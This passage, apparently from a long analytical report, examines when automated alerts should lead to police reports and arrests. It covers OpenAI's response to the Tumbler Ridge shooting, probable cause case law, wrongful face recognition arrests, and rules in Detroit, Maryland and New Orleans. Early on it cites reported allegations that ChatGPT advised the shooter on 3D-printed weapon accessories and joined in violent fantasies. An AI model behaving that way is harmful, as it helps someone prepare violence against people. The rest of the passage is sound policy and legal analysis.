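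The police can find out, and in this case they would have had about eight months to do so. Officers could have taken steps short of an armed response, such as checking for registered weapons, speaking to the family or visiting. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented the shooting. The killings also do not prove that the reviewers misjudged the evidence. Judging how strong a warning the account gave would require knowing how many users with similar accounts never hurt anyone.

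Newer allegations could make the warning look stronger. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media report that ChatGPT advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and took part in violent fantasies in the months before the attack.

Within weeks, Canadian ministers told OpenAI to change its procedures or face legislation, The Logic reported. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, then said the company would review previously flagged cases and report any that met its new standard, although an OpenAI spokesperson did not confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). Another idea, according to the legal clinic CIPPIC, was for Canadian experts to assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should hear of them. These experts would not work for the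 company, but they would still be reading the same messages.

In June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). British Columbia said the bill fell short of what it wanted. In September the province announced a lawsuit in California against OpenAI for failing to notify the police, according to Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026). The province also asked for a change to Canada's Criminal Code. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the shooting.

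### Lower or higher thresholds

The argument for reporting more is that L can be very large. A school shooting can kill many people, and the company may be the only one to have seen a warning. After Tumbler Ridge, the premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. A company that sets its own standard may also weigh the embarrassment of reporting its customers, which doesn't matter to the people at risk.

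In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues against lowering the standard because users could face police investigations over private conversations, and the same duty might extend to email, text messages and stored documents. Geist would first require companies to publish their criteria and the number of reports they make. Publishing this information would also help settle the argument, because outsiders currently cannot estimate p or the number of innocent people a lower standard would affect.

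Police could receive many reports about innocent people, since very few users are planning an attack. If one user in ten million is, and reviewers wrongly refer one in 100,000 of the rest, police will receive about 100 reports about innocent people for every real attacker. Futurism warns that someone could also impersonate an enemy and type threats into a chatbot to have armed police sent to that person's home. People with violent thoughts may also stop discussing them with a chatbot that could have steered them towards help.

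Officers who have answered many false alarms may also respond more slowly to a real one. A lower alert threshold does not always catch more attackers, either. Omnilert's software gave no warning before a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, and a survivor has sued the company. Omnilert has said the gunman was not close enough to the cameras, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. If so, a lower threshold might have produced more false alarms and still missed him.

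Much of the disagreement goes away if the threshold depends on the response. C is large for officers with drawn guns and much smaller for a phone call to a coach, a talk with a school counsellor or a visit from an unhurried officer. If a visit did a twentieth of the harm of an armed confrontation and was just as likely to prevent the attack, the threshold in the earlier example would fall from about 1% to 0.05%. A visit is a poor response to a man walking into a school with a rifle, but it might suit a user who writes about violence months before doing anything. OpenAI's standard of "imminent" risk can therefore be too strict for deciding whether to arrange a visit, and an alert like the one at Kenwood is too weak to justify sending eight armed officers.

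## Whether an alert can justify an arrest

Police may be right to rush to a school on a small chance that somebody there has a gun, but in the United States they need probable cause to arrest anyone. An officer who arrests the wrong person on a company's alert can defend the arrest with an argument in four steps:

1. Courts presume that a named citizen or business reporting a crime is reliable.
2. A named business reported this crime.
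3. Its report included a match from its software.
4. The officer therefore had probable cause.

The argument works well when a shop guard saw a theft, but much less well when the guard is passing on a computer alert.

### What the company witnessed

The modern law on informants comes from the US Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Illinois v. Gates*. Police in an Illinois suburb had received an anonymous letter accusing a married couple of dealing drugs. It predicted that the wife would drive to Florida and that the husband would fly down and drive the car back. Officers found that the couple's travel largely matched the letter, and a judge issued a search warrant.

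Until then, police had to show both that an informant was truthful and how the informant got the information. The Supreme Court replaced these two requirements with a single test of whether all the circumstances together give a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime. An informant's honesty and basis of knowledge still matter, but strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

*Gates* also supports the presumption about named citizens. The justices remarked that if a plainly honest citizen reports a crime and could be prosecuted for inventing it, judges need not look closely at how the citizen knows about it. A casino or bank is easy to find and has a reputation to lose, so it is reasonable to presume its staff are not lying.

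However, honest people can be wrong. The presumption developed for victims and eyewitnesses, who describe what they saw. A guard who reports a face match has seen only that a customer is present and resembles a photograph. The company's records show that it barred the man in the photograph, but its only evidence that the customer is that man is the software's match and the resemblance.

Later rulings gave weight to what the informant saw. In *Navarette v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court narrowly upheld a traffic stop that followed an anonymous emergency call, partly because the caller said that the truck had just run her off the road. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Police found a young man matching that description and searched him. The Court ruled the search illegal because the matching clothing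 did not confirm that he was armed.

The federal appeals court for the western states applied similar reasoning to a business's accusation in *Fuller v. M.G. Jewelry* (1991), in which jewellers had accused two customers of stealing a ring. The court held that police could not rely solely on the accusation and had to look into how the jewellers knew, or interview other witnesses. If an officer asks a casino's guards how they identified someone, the officer will learn that the identification came from software and can then ask how often the software is wrong.

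Relaying a claim from one person to another does not make it better grounds for an arrest. In *Whiteley v. Warden* (1971), police arrested a man because of a radio bulletin from another force. The Supreme Court said the officers were entitled to assume the bulletin had a proper basis, but the arrest was still illegal because the bulletin had none.

### Treating software as an informant

The reasons for trusting a named citizen do not apply to software, because it cannot be honest or dishonest and nobody can prosecute it for a false report. Whether to trust it depends on how often its alerts are right. Courts have faced this question with other kinds of alert, including those of drug-sniffing dogs.

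In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a unanimous Supreme Court held that an alert from a dog that has done well in controlled tests can justify searching a car, unless the defendant shows a reason to doubt it. The justices did not require records of the dog's mistakes on the street. The ruling is probably the best precedent for a company that wants police to act on its alerts, because the company could cite its software's results in NIST's tests. But good test results alone do not establish how many of a casino's alerts are right.

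*Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014) is less favourable to alerts. A police camera misread one digit of Denise Green's number plate and flagged her car as stolen. Officers stopped her at gunpoint without checking the plate, although the stolen vehicle was a different make. The appeals court ruled that a jury could find the officers lacked even reasonable suspicion, the lower standard for a brief stop.

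An officer could have cleared Green at once by reading the plate, but comparing two photographs may not clear someone who looks like the suspect. A court that treated the two checks as equally reliable would overestimate how much an officer had verified by glancing at the photographs.

The Supreme Court has refused to put a number on probable cause. When the law professor C. M. A. McCauliff surveyed federal judges in 1982, their answers averaged a little under 50%. By that measure, an alert in the illustrative casino falls well short, because it is right 15% of the time. So does an alert confirmed by the guard who accepts 40% of lookalikes, which is right 30% of the time. But if the software wrongly flagged only one innocent visitor in 100,000, an alert would be right 95% of the time, so in principle it could be enough by itself. However, the officer who receives an alert seldom knows whether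 the system that produced it is that accurate.

The officer must also weigh evidence of innocence that he already has, such as a valid licence in another name. He generally has no duty to look for more of it once he has probable cause. If a match alone is enough for probable cause, he can ignore a suspect's offer to fetch a pay stub from the car. Otherwise, he needs more evidence before making an arrest.

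Many police policies prohibit arrests based on a match alone. Under the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy, for example, a search result "does not establish probable cause to arrest or obtain a search warrant". But an arrest that violates such a policy may still be constitutional. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld an arrest that state law did not allow, because the officer had probable cause.

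### A match alone, and a match with a witness

The clearest ruling against arrests based on a face recognition match alone came on November 6, 2026, in the Kentucky case *Osorio v. Kilmer*. Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing Ryan Kilmer, a Florence detective, for false arrest and malicious prosecution over his arrest for cheque fraud, which reports date to either 2024 or January 2025. Osorio alleges that Kilmer relied solely on face recognition and did not properly verify the result, although the department's policy treated matches only as leads.

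Federal judge S. Chad Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime, according to ID Tech, quoting Reuters. He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage.

Meredith was deciding whether the suit could go ahead, so he had to assume Osorio's allegations were true. Kilmer may still show that he had other evidence, and he can ask for immunity again once both sides have gathered their evidence. Other judges do not have to follow the ruling. It also does little to weaken another officer's claim to immunity, because courts usually look for a ruling from an appeals court or the Supreme Court when deciding whether the law was clearly established.

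Kilmer can appeal the denial of immunity without waiting for a trial. If he appealed and lost, the ruling could set the precedent that is now missing and bind federal judges in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

The words "nothing more than" also limit the ruling, because police often have other evidence. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in 2023. A face search on petrol station video had produced her name, and the victim had then picked her from six photographs. She sued the detective with support from the ACLU, but federal judge Judith Levy ruled for the detective in August 2025 without a trial.

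Levy wrote that face searches "may be fundamentally unreliable" because of flaws in the software and mistakes by its operators, in a passage the ACLU quotes in a later brief. But in the federal circuit that includes both Michigan and Kentucky, an eyewitness's identification is normally enough on its own for probable cause, unless the officer has reason to think the witness is lying or mistaken. Because a judge had issued a warrant, Woodruff also had the harder task of showing that the detective had knowingly or recklessly misled that judge about something important.

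The two rulings are compatible, but together they leave a large gap. A detective with a false match can make the case look much stronger by showing the match to a witness, who may well pick the same lookalike. Courts generally count the witness's identification as corroboration because it comes from another person, and they do not require it to be independent of the match.

Under the existing rule, an officer who knows that software chose the suspect for resembling the offender arguably has reason to think the witness may be mistaken. If courts accepted this, an identification from a lineup built around a software match would no longer be enough by itself to justify an arrest, and police would also need evidence such as phone records or the stolen property.

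### The search of Qeyeon Tolbert's apartment

In the Cleveland homicide case, detectives had considerable evidence besides the match. City cameras had filmed a man in dark Adidas clothes shooting Blake Story in February 2024, then running towards 403 East 152nd Street. About a week later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk go from that area to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to the state's fusion center, an intelligence group. The center ran a Clearview search that returned Qeyeon Tolbert as a possible match, and police concluded that he was on parole at Apartment 1 of 403 East 152nd Street.

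The detective's affidavit stated that police had "received an identification" through the fusion center. It did not mention the software or the warning printed on the software's results. According to the ACLU, the search had returned at least eight candidate photographs. Police found a pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit in the apartment, and a grand jury indicted Tolbert for murder.

In January 2025 the trial judge, Richard McMonagle, suppressed everything police had found there. He compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. Prosecutors did not plan to show the match to a jury, so the dispute was about the evidence it had led to.

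Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* warns that official accounts tend to omit the AI step once police have physical evidence. A pistol in a suspect's home makes a convincing case even if nobody mentions how police chose the home. Tolbert could challenge the search only because the prosecutor eventually disclosed the AI step.

The state appealed, and in September 2025 a three-judge panel reversed the suppression in *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025) without deciding whether a match can establish probable cause. McMonagle had not made the necessary findings, so the panel sent the case back for them.

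Under *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court case, the judge first decides whether the officer made a false statement in the affidavit deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. A misleading omission can also count. If the officer did make such a statement, the judge removes the false material and decides whether the rest of the affidavit still establishes probable cause.

In the Ohio case *State v. Castagnola*, a detective inferred that a suspect had searched for an address on his computer and presented the inference as a fact. Under the test from that case, Ohio judges ask how directly a hidden inference bears on probable cause and how complicated the reasoning behind it is. The more the inference matters and the less obvious it is, the more the magistrate needs a chance to test it. Reporting a "likely match" as an "identification" seems a good example of what this test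 is meant to catch.

The state later appealed a second time, and in April 2026 the ACLU and its allies filed their brief defending the suppression. They argue that the affidavit fails without the match, but the question is closer than they suggest. Without the sentence about the identification, the affidavit still described a shooter who ran towards the building and a similar man who later went in and out of its front door, and police did not need to know his name to search the place where he lived.

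But the affidavit left out two other facts that Tolbert's lawyers raised. No video showed the shooter entering 403 on the night of the killing, and the lawyers said he had gone in and out of number 363 instead. Only the sentence about the match used a parole address to link the suspect to Apartment 1, and Tolbert disputes that the state's records listed that address.

If the parole address was right, it strongly supported the match. Clearview had searched billions of photographs without using the address, and a random lookalike would be very unlikely to live in the building detectives were already watching. But the face in the search came from the shop's video, not from the shooting, so even a perfect match could only identify the shopper and could not show that he was the killer. To connect him to the shooting, police had his build, hair, clothes and walk.

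### What a warrant does to later checks

A warrant requires a judge's decision before an arrest, but it can also remove a check afterwards. When police arrest someone without a warrant, a judge must normally decide within 48 hours whether they had probable cause. An arrest on a warrant doesn't require this later decision, because a judge has already found probable cause.

Jailers can rely on the warrant too. In *Baker v. McCollan* (1979), police arrested a man on a warrant in his name, but the person they wanted was his brother, who had been using his identity. The sheriff's office held the arrested man for several days before comparing him with a photograph of his brother. The Supreme Court ruled that this did not violate the man's constitutional rights, because a sheriff holding someone on a valid warrant does not have to investigate every claim of innocence.

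If someone is arrested outside the state seeking them, the local courts can do even less. Under *Michigan v. Doran* (1978), once the local governor has agreed to hand the prisoner over, a local judge may check whether the paperwork is in order, whether the state seeking the prisoner has charged them, and whether the prisoner is the person named in the request, but may not reconsider probable cause.

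Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a false military identity card to withdraw money from banks. US marshals arrested Angela Lipps on a warrant in the case at her home in Tennessee on July 14, 2025. The ACLU counts hers among at least two wrongful arrests that followed wrong results from Clearview. An identity check in Tennessee could only have confirmed that she was the Angela Lipps named in the warrant. The people who could determine whether she was the woman in the banks' footage were more than a thousand miles away.

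Reports differ on how long Lipps was in jail because they count different periods. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers from North Dakota collected her on October 30. She was freed on December 24, when prosecutors dropped the case after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. The total was 163 days, which matches the "five months" in a New York Times headline. Lipps is suing the city of Fargo and a detective. Fargo's police have acknowledged some errors, but the city denies liability.

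Those bank records existed before the arrest. If a detective had obtained them before asking for the warrant, they would have provided an independent check, and Lipps would probably not have gone to jail.

A warrant also makes it harder to sue. The Supreme Court has called a magistrate's approval the clearest sign that an officer acted reasonably, so someone wrongly arrested usually has to challenge the affidavit. Robert Dillon's lawyers do this in the *First Amended Complaint*. They argue that no reasonable magistrate would have found probable cause if the affidavit had included what they say the officer left out, including Dillon's credible denial and the physical features that distinguished him from the suspect.

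In *The Face of Criminality*, Jones (2026) proposes regulating face recognition through warrants. A judge who had to approve the face recognition search would at least know that software was involved. But warrants would not affect company alerts, because companies run their searches before the police hear of them.

### Who can be made to pay

| Defendant | Usual claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
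| Officer | Arrest or prosecution without probable cause | Qualified immunity |
| City | Its policy, custom or lack of training caused the arrest | A single mistake is rarely enough |
| Company | False imprisonment, malicious prosecution, defamation or negligence | Police made the decision, and the law protects people who report crimes |

Whether an officer gets qualified immunity depends on earlier cases. Judges can reach different results on similar facts, partly because they disagree about how closely the earlier cases must match. Meredith refused Kilmer immunity, while the judge in Killinger's case granted it for the arrest. Jager testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that he had none, according to the amended complaint as quoted by Biometric Update. His own view of the arrest did not decide the matter, because the test is what a reasonable officer could have believed.

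Police officers rarely pay damages themselves, even when they lose a lawsuit. The law professor Joanna Schwartz found in 2014 that governments had paid about 99.98% of the money that people recovered in civil rights cases against police. The prospect of damages may therefore worry a city's lawyers more than it worries the officer at the scene.

To win against a city, the victim must show that the city's policy or custom caused the arrest, or that the city was deliberately indifferent to an obvious need for training. Courts usually look for a pattern of similar violations, which is hard to prove when the people affected do not know software was involved.

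A good written policy can protect the city from liability while leaving the officer exposed to it. Florence's rule that a match is only a lead helps Osorio argue that Kilmer acted unreasonably, but it would also help the city argue that it had told him not to treat a match as anything more. To hold the city liable, the victim would then have to show that officers routinely ignored the rule and that their superiors let them. Some cities settle instead, as Detroit did in 2024, when it agreed to pay Robert Williams $300,000.

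Federal civil rights law generally does not apply to a company that merely calls the police, because the company is not part of the government. It can apply if the company and the police work together closely enough. In *Tsao v. Desert Palace* (2012), a federal appeals court held that a Las Vegas casino had acted with state authority when its guard, under an arrangement with the police, issued a gambler a citation for trespassing. The casino was still not liable under federal law because the gambler had not shown that its policy caused a violation.

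Most claims against companies therefore depend on state law. A person who gives police honest but mistaken information is usually not liable for false imprisonment or malicious prosecution if the police then decide for themselves whether to act. Many courts also reject negligence claims over honest reports, for fear that people would stop calling the police. In most states, a company can be liable for defamation only if it knew its report was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Banks have broader protection for reports of suspicious transactions, and platforms have the immunity that William Lawshe tried to overcome.

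These rules can leave an innocent person unable to sue anyone successfully. The company says the police made an independent decision, and the officer says relying on the company was reasonable. Both defences can succeed in the same case, even though the first assumes that the officer used his own judgement and the second excuses him for not doing so.

One remedy would be to make a company liable if it presents a software match as its own observation or withholds evidence against the match. This would still protect honest witnesses, and it would give companies a reason to tell police where an accusation came from.

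### Reasonable suspicion in England

English police can arrest someone without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds for suspecting an offence, which is in principle a lower standard than probable cause. In *Hussien v Chong Fook Kam* (1970), Lord Devlin described suspicion as "a state of conjecture or surmise where proof is lacking". A face match that an officer has compared with the person in front of him might well meet that standard.

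The officer must still have his own grounds for the arrest. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary*, a Northern Irish case of 1996, the House of Lords held that an officer may rely on what other people tell him, but that an order to make an arrest is not enough. A guard's identification would be a weak basis for arrest if the officer did not know the reasons for it. English law also requires the arrest to be necessary, for example to establish the person's name or to allow a prompt investigation. An officer who could settle the matter by looking at a pay stub would struggle to show that the arrest was necessary.

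English police have no equivalent of qualified immunity. If somebody sues for false imprisonment, the police must prove that the arrest was lawful, and the chief constable is liable for the officer's mistake. An English officer may need less evidence than an American officer to arrest a person whom software has wrongly flagged, but if the arrest was unlawful, that person has a much better chance of compensation than in most of the United States.

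## Rules on what police may do with an alert

Courts usually decide whether an arrest was lawful long after it happened, but legislatures and police departments can set rules that apply beforehand. The weakest rules cover only how officers should regard a face match. Stricter ones specify what other evidence officers need, who must approve an arrest and whom officers must tell about the software. Most of these rules deal with searches that police run or request, so they may not apply when a casino reports its own match to police.

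### Labels and training

The simplest rule is a warning label. The Michigan State Police, who run searches for other forces, print one in capital letters on their match reports. As quoted by NACDL, it states that the document is an investigative lead only and "is not probable cause to arrest". The label is meant to make officers look for other evidence but sets no minimum, so almost any further step counts as compliance. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams even though the match report that named him carried this warning.

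New York's police have a similar rule. In one case, detectives investigating a sock theft texted a match to a witness and asked whether this was the man who had often come into the store. They had taken another step, but their question suggested the answer.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) is the best evidence of how often officers ignore such rules. Its reporters found 75 departments that used face recognition, 40 of which shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Records from 23 departments were detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match", the same phrase Officer Jager used in Reno.

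The figure counts departments, so it does not mean that two-thirds of the arrests lacked evidence. The 23 departments were also not a random sample, and many of the people they arrested may have been guilty. Police in Florence, Kentucky, where Osorio is suing a detective, have a lead-only policy, but the Post found that they had made four uncorroborated arrests. One of the four people had pleaded guilty, and the other cases were still open. Still, the investigation is strong evidence that officers often disregard a written policy.

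Several departments told the Post that officers can judge for themselves whether two photographs show the same person. Louis Kelly, the prosecutor responsible for Florence, agreed that officers should be free to use "common sense and available methods". An officer who compares the photographs himself may believe he has investigated the lead and complied with the rules, although he has only repeated the software's comparison.

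Training is supposed to correct that belief. Detroit now teaches detectives how a search works, why poor photographs cause mistakes and why a match does not identify anyone. Attendance records do not show what officers do afterwards. St. Louis County's police told the Post that they train officers to find "independent, corroborative evidence" and require supervisors to review cases in which a match helps lead to an arrest. In 2021, a detective from the county built a case on a match and a badly run lineup, but the training may have come later, as Reno's did.

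### What counts as corroboration

A duty to corroborate requires officers to have evidence besides the alert before they arrest anyone. Many policies and laws word this duty as a ban on using a match as the "sole basis" for an arrest, which police can satisfy with very weak additional evidence.

Two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a St. Louis train platform around the end of 2020. Feldman suffered a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing. Months later, a detective searched a mugshot database using a blurred picture of an attacker in a hood and surgical mask. The software returned several candidates, including Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the scene. The city's policy called such results "nonscientific" and said they should not be the sole basis for any decision.

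Officers then showed Feldman six photographs. He discarded Gatlin's and pointed to another man, then said he was unsure which of the two it was. A detective encouraged him to imagine both men in a stocking cap, and Feldman picked Gatlin, which gave police evidence besides the match. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release.

A stricter Maryland law took effect in October 2024. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024), a match can help establish probable cause only with "additional, independently obtained evidence establishing probable cause or a positive identification". Read literally, the law requires the other evidence to be enough by itself, so the match would add nothing to the legal case for an arrest. A court might instead require only that the match and the other evidence be enough together.

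"Independently obtained" is also ambiguous. It could cover anything from a separate source, including a witness's choice of the same lookalike from a lineup. The ACLU of Maryland asked the state police for stronger protections in their model policy. The published version did not clearly rule out counting a lineup created with face recognition as independent evidence, Government Technology reported.

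The law requires a trained person to verify every match before police use it, and it bars searches for most ordinary thefts and frauds. Courts generally have to exclude evidence from a search that breaks the law's limits, and people can sue an agency to make it comply. Each agency must audit itself every year and publish how many searches it ran and how many possible matches led to further investigation. But the public reports do not have to include how many people police arrested, or on what other evidence, so readers may not be able to tell whether officers follow the corroboration rule.

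Other states have looser rules. Washington State's 2020 law, for example, bars police from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause but lets them combine it with any other lawfully obtained evidence. At least 15 states restrict or regulate the technology in some way, according to BridgeDetroit. Newer proposals do not always add protection. *Law Enforcement*, a bill introduced in Maryland in 2026, would let police search images from cameras on the outside of homes when investigating certain crimes.

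### The Detroit settlement

Detroit adopted its first face recognition policy in 2019. Under the policy, a match was only a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest. An analyst had to verify each match, and a supervisor had to approve it. Police still arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023 after a match and a lineup.

The 2024 settlement with Robert Williams addresses that combination. Its terms are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) and impose requirements at each stage of a case.

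| Stage | What Detroit police must do |
|---|---|
| Search | Use still images only, and only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasions |
| Match | Have two examiners and a supervisor sign off on it |
| Photo lineup | Have a supervisor confirm beforehand that other reliable evidence points to the suspect |
| Arrest or warrant request | Have "additional independent reliable evidence" and written approval from two commanding officers |
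| Charge | Give the prosecutor the reports on the search |

Under the policy, a match and a lineup identification together are no longer enough for an arrest. Police also need other evidence, such as phone data, DNA, a timeline or eyewitness testimony. The approval form has a box for "Witness Statements", so a commander has to find out whether the witness did more than pick the suspect from a lineup.

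The lineup rules also ban police from using the photograph that the software found. This ban would achieve little by itself, because another picture of the same man would resemble the offender too. Requiring other evidence first is much more useful, because it should prevent most lineups built around a false match. The witness must also have seen the suspect in person, unlike the guard who picked Williams. Someone who does not know which photograph shows the suspect must run the lineup, and police must normally record it on video.

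Examiners approve a match by judging the faces, so even two of them may accept a lookalike. A state examiner who had wrongly matched Williams testified in 2023 that she "loved" his facial hair pattern and the thickness of his lips. Commanders review the rest of the evidence, so they can stop a case even if the faces look identical to them.

Officers also have more reason to follow these rules than they would an ordinary policy. Violations are major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal. Until June 2028, the federal court can enforce the settlement, and the city may not weaken the settlement's main protections.

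Detroit's police now run far fewer face recognition searches. BridgeDetroit reports 115 requests in 2020, 28 searches in 2024 and 9 in 2025, which was 91% fewer than in 2023. The department credits the stricter rules. It stopped paying for face recognition software in 2022 but still ran about 100 searches in 2023, so ending the payments does not explain the decline.

The searches also produce leads less often. About 60% of the 2020 requests produced a possible match. Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025), which covers the year up to December 28, shows one lead from nine searches. If 60% of searches still produced a lead, nine searches would produce at most one lead only about 4 times in 1,000. Examiners may have become stricter, or officers may now save searches for difficult cases.

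The weekly report lists no policy violations in 2025, but the department writes that report itself. It told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how many searches have led to an arrest or conviction, so nobody can tell from its figures whether the remaining arrests are based on better evidence. The settlement also required police to audit arrests that had followed matches since 2017, check each case for independent evidence, and notify prosecutors if there was none. In spring 2026, the department said the audit was complete but did not immediately provide a summary of its findings.

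### Telling the judge and the defence

Disclosure lets people outside the police test a match. Detroit police must attach a report on the search to any warrant request. The report must include the original image, any edits made to it, and the number of other photographs of the same person in the database. If the database contains five pictures of a man and the software matched only one, its failure to match the other four may be evidence that he is not the suspect.

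Under the policy, a warrant request goes to the county prosecutor. This ensures that a prosecutor receives the report, but a judge may see it only if the prosecutor passes it on. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that police and prosecutors must also tell defence lawyers when face recognition was used as evidence.

Maryland prosecutors must tell the defence which systems and databases police searched and disclose every result that led to further investigation. They might not have to disclose a candidate whom police ignored, although he could be the real offender. A 2022 Virginia law bars police from citing a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause. Police must therefore rely on other evidence, but the judge may never learn that a match led them to it.

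In January 2025, only seven states explicitly required police or prosecutors to disclose the use of face recognition, according to the Post. The complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified". His lawyer, Brooke Lima, learned of the face recognition search from a police report and challenged it. Months after his arrest, an officer mentioned in a deposition that he had recorded the lineup on video. The judge watched the video in February 2024 and immediately ruled that the identification could not be used. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. Disclosure helped clear Gatlin, but it would have helped far more if a judge had seen the video before the arrest.

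### Matches that a company runs

The Maryland law covers only technology that police use or direct others to use. If a casino runs its own search and reports the result, the duties to corroborate and disclose a match do not apply, although the officer still needs probable cause. It is also unclear whether the law would have applied to the search that returned Kimberlee Williams's name, because nobody knows whether the person who ran it worked for the police.

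The table shows how the main rules would apply to a company's own match.

| Rule | Does it cover a company's own match? |
|---|---|
| Michigan State Police label | No, it appears on the agency's own reports |
| Training | Yes, if it reaches the officers who take the call |
| Maryland's duty to corroborate | No, unless police directed the search |
| Detroit's duty to corroborate before an arrest | Arguably, because it does not specify who ran the search |
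| Detroit's rule on evidence before a photo lineup | Yes, it applies to every photo lineup |
| Detroit's approvals and search reports | Apparently not, because they follow from a police search |
| Maryland's disclosure rule | No, unless police directed the search |

Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that requires businesses using face recognition on their premises to notify customers with signs at the entrance, according to Recording Law's *Connecticut Requires Facial-Recognition Signs (PA 26-64)* (2026). These signs do not help an officer decide whether a match is right.

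Even a good rule on face matches can miss a company's other mistakes. In July 2024, Miami police ran video from Truist bank through face recognition and arrested Jason Vernau over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. He spent three days in jail. The software had identified him correctly, but a Truist investigator had sent the wrong clip, according to a prosecutor's summary. Vernau had cashed a genuine $1,500 cheque at the same branch on the same day as the fraud.

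A lineup could have confirmed that Vernau was the man in the video, and his phone records could have confirmed that he was at the bank, but neither would have shown that he cashed the fraudulent cheque. His lawyer said police never checked his bank accounts or the time of the transaction. A rule that requires evidence linking the suspect to the crime, not just to the picture, would have protected him better.

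### Project NOLA

In New Orleans, a private camera network gave police a way around the city's rules. A 2022 ordinance allowed officers to use face recognition to look for specific suspects but not for general surveillance. Officers had to send a still image to a state intelligence centre, which would return a match only if two trained examiners agreed.

Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, added live face recognition to its cameras the same year. By December 2025, about 200 of its cameras were scanning for some 250 people on its "hot lists", according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). Police wanted some of these people, and Lagarde had added others because he believed they were involved in serious crime. On busy days, the system produced hundreds of hits, possibly because the same people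 walked past many cameras or because many of the hits were wrong.

When face recognition software in New Orleans found a possible match, an app alerted officers on their phones, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025). These alerts bypassed the state's examiners. They contributed to dozens of arrests, and the people arrested did not learn of the software's role, according to Stanley's *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (2026).

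The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 while The Washington Post was asking about them. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that she then asked the city council to loosen the rules. The council considered but did not pass an ordinance that would have permitted such cooperation and added reporting requirements. Meanwhile, Project NOLA kept track of who the police were looking for and sent the police what Lagarde called "unsolicited" tips.

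Emails that a privacy researcher obtained suggest that the pause was incomplete. In November 2025, officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects for him to find, and he told one detective that he had "reactivated" her account. According to Stanley of the ACLU, the police department dismissed the researcher's complaints, saying that these requests were not a "use" of face recognition.

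Lagarde says his system has safeguards. Police must give a case number with each request, and owners of the buildings that host the cameras can unplug them. But the people the cameras film have no such choice. The law professor Ryan Calo calls the arrangement a "shell game", because surveillance by private citizens could avoid legal limits on the police. A rule that applied to stops and arrests, no matter who ran the search, would be harder to avoid in this way.

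### What strict rules might cost

Police argue that face recognition solves crimes that would otherwise go unsolved. The British Home Office credits it with helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The Michigan State Police warn that banning face recognition would make investigations "lengthy, inefficient, and costly", because examiners would have to analyse images by hand.

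These are good reasons not to ban searches, but weaker reasons not to require more evidence before an arrest. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators combined face recognition with phone locations and social media posts, and the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. The Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell security technology, also supports barring arrests based solely on a match, although it opposes "undue limits" on investigators (*Maryland Set to Enact Nation’s Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use*, 2024).

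Kirkpatrick's best example is the recapture of two men who had escaped from a New Orleans jail in May 2025. Newser reported that police credited Project NOLA's cameras with spotting them quickly. Waiting for two state examiners might have let the men get away. However, police already had grounds to arrest them, so they needed the match only to find the men and confirm who they were, not to prove that anyone had committed a crime.

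A duty to corroborate is more likely to let a guilty person go free when a blurred video is the only evidence and nobody can find phone records, stolen property or a witness who knows the suspect. Detroit's figures suggest that this could happen. About 70 requests produced possible matches there in 2020, compared with one lead in 2025, and some of the missing leads would probably have helped to solve violent crimes. But the department cannot say how many of the earlier matches led to convictions, so its figures do not show how many cases it has lost because of the stricter rules.

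## Changing what reviewers see and when they see it

Rules such as Detroit's tell police what evidence they need before an arrest. A company can also catch more false alerts before it calls the police, by changing what its reviewers see and in what order. Forensic scientists have proposed several such changes, but few have been tested on face matches, and the best-known one failed in two recent experiments.

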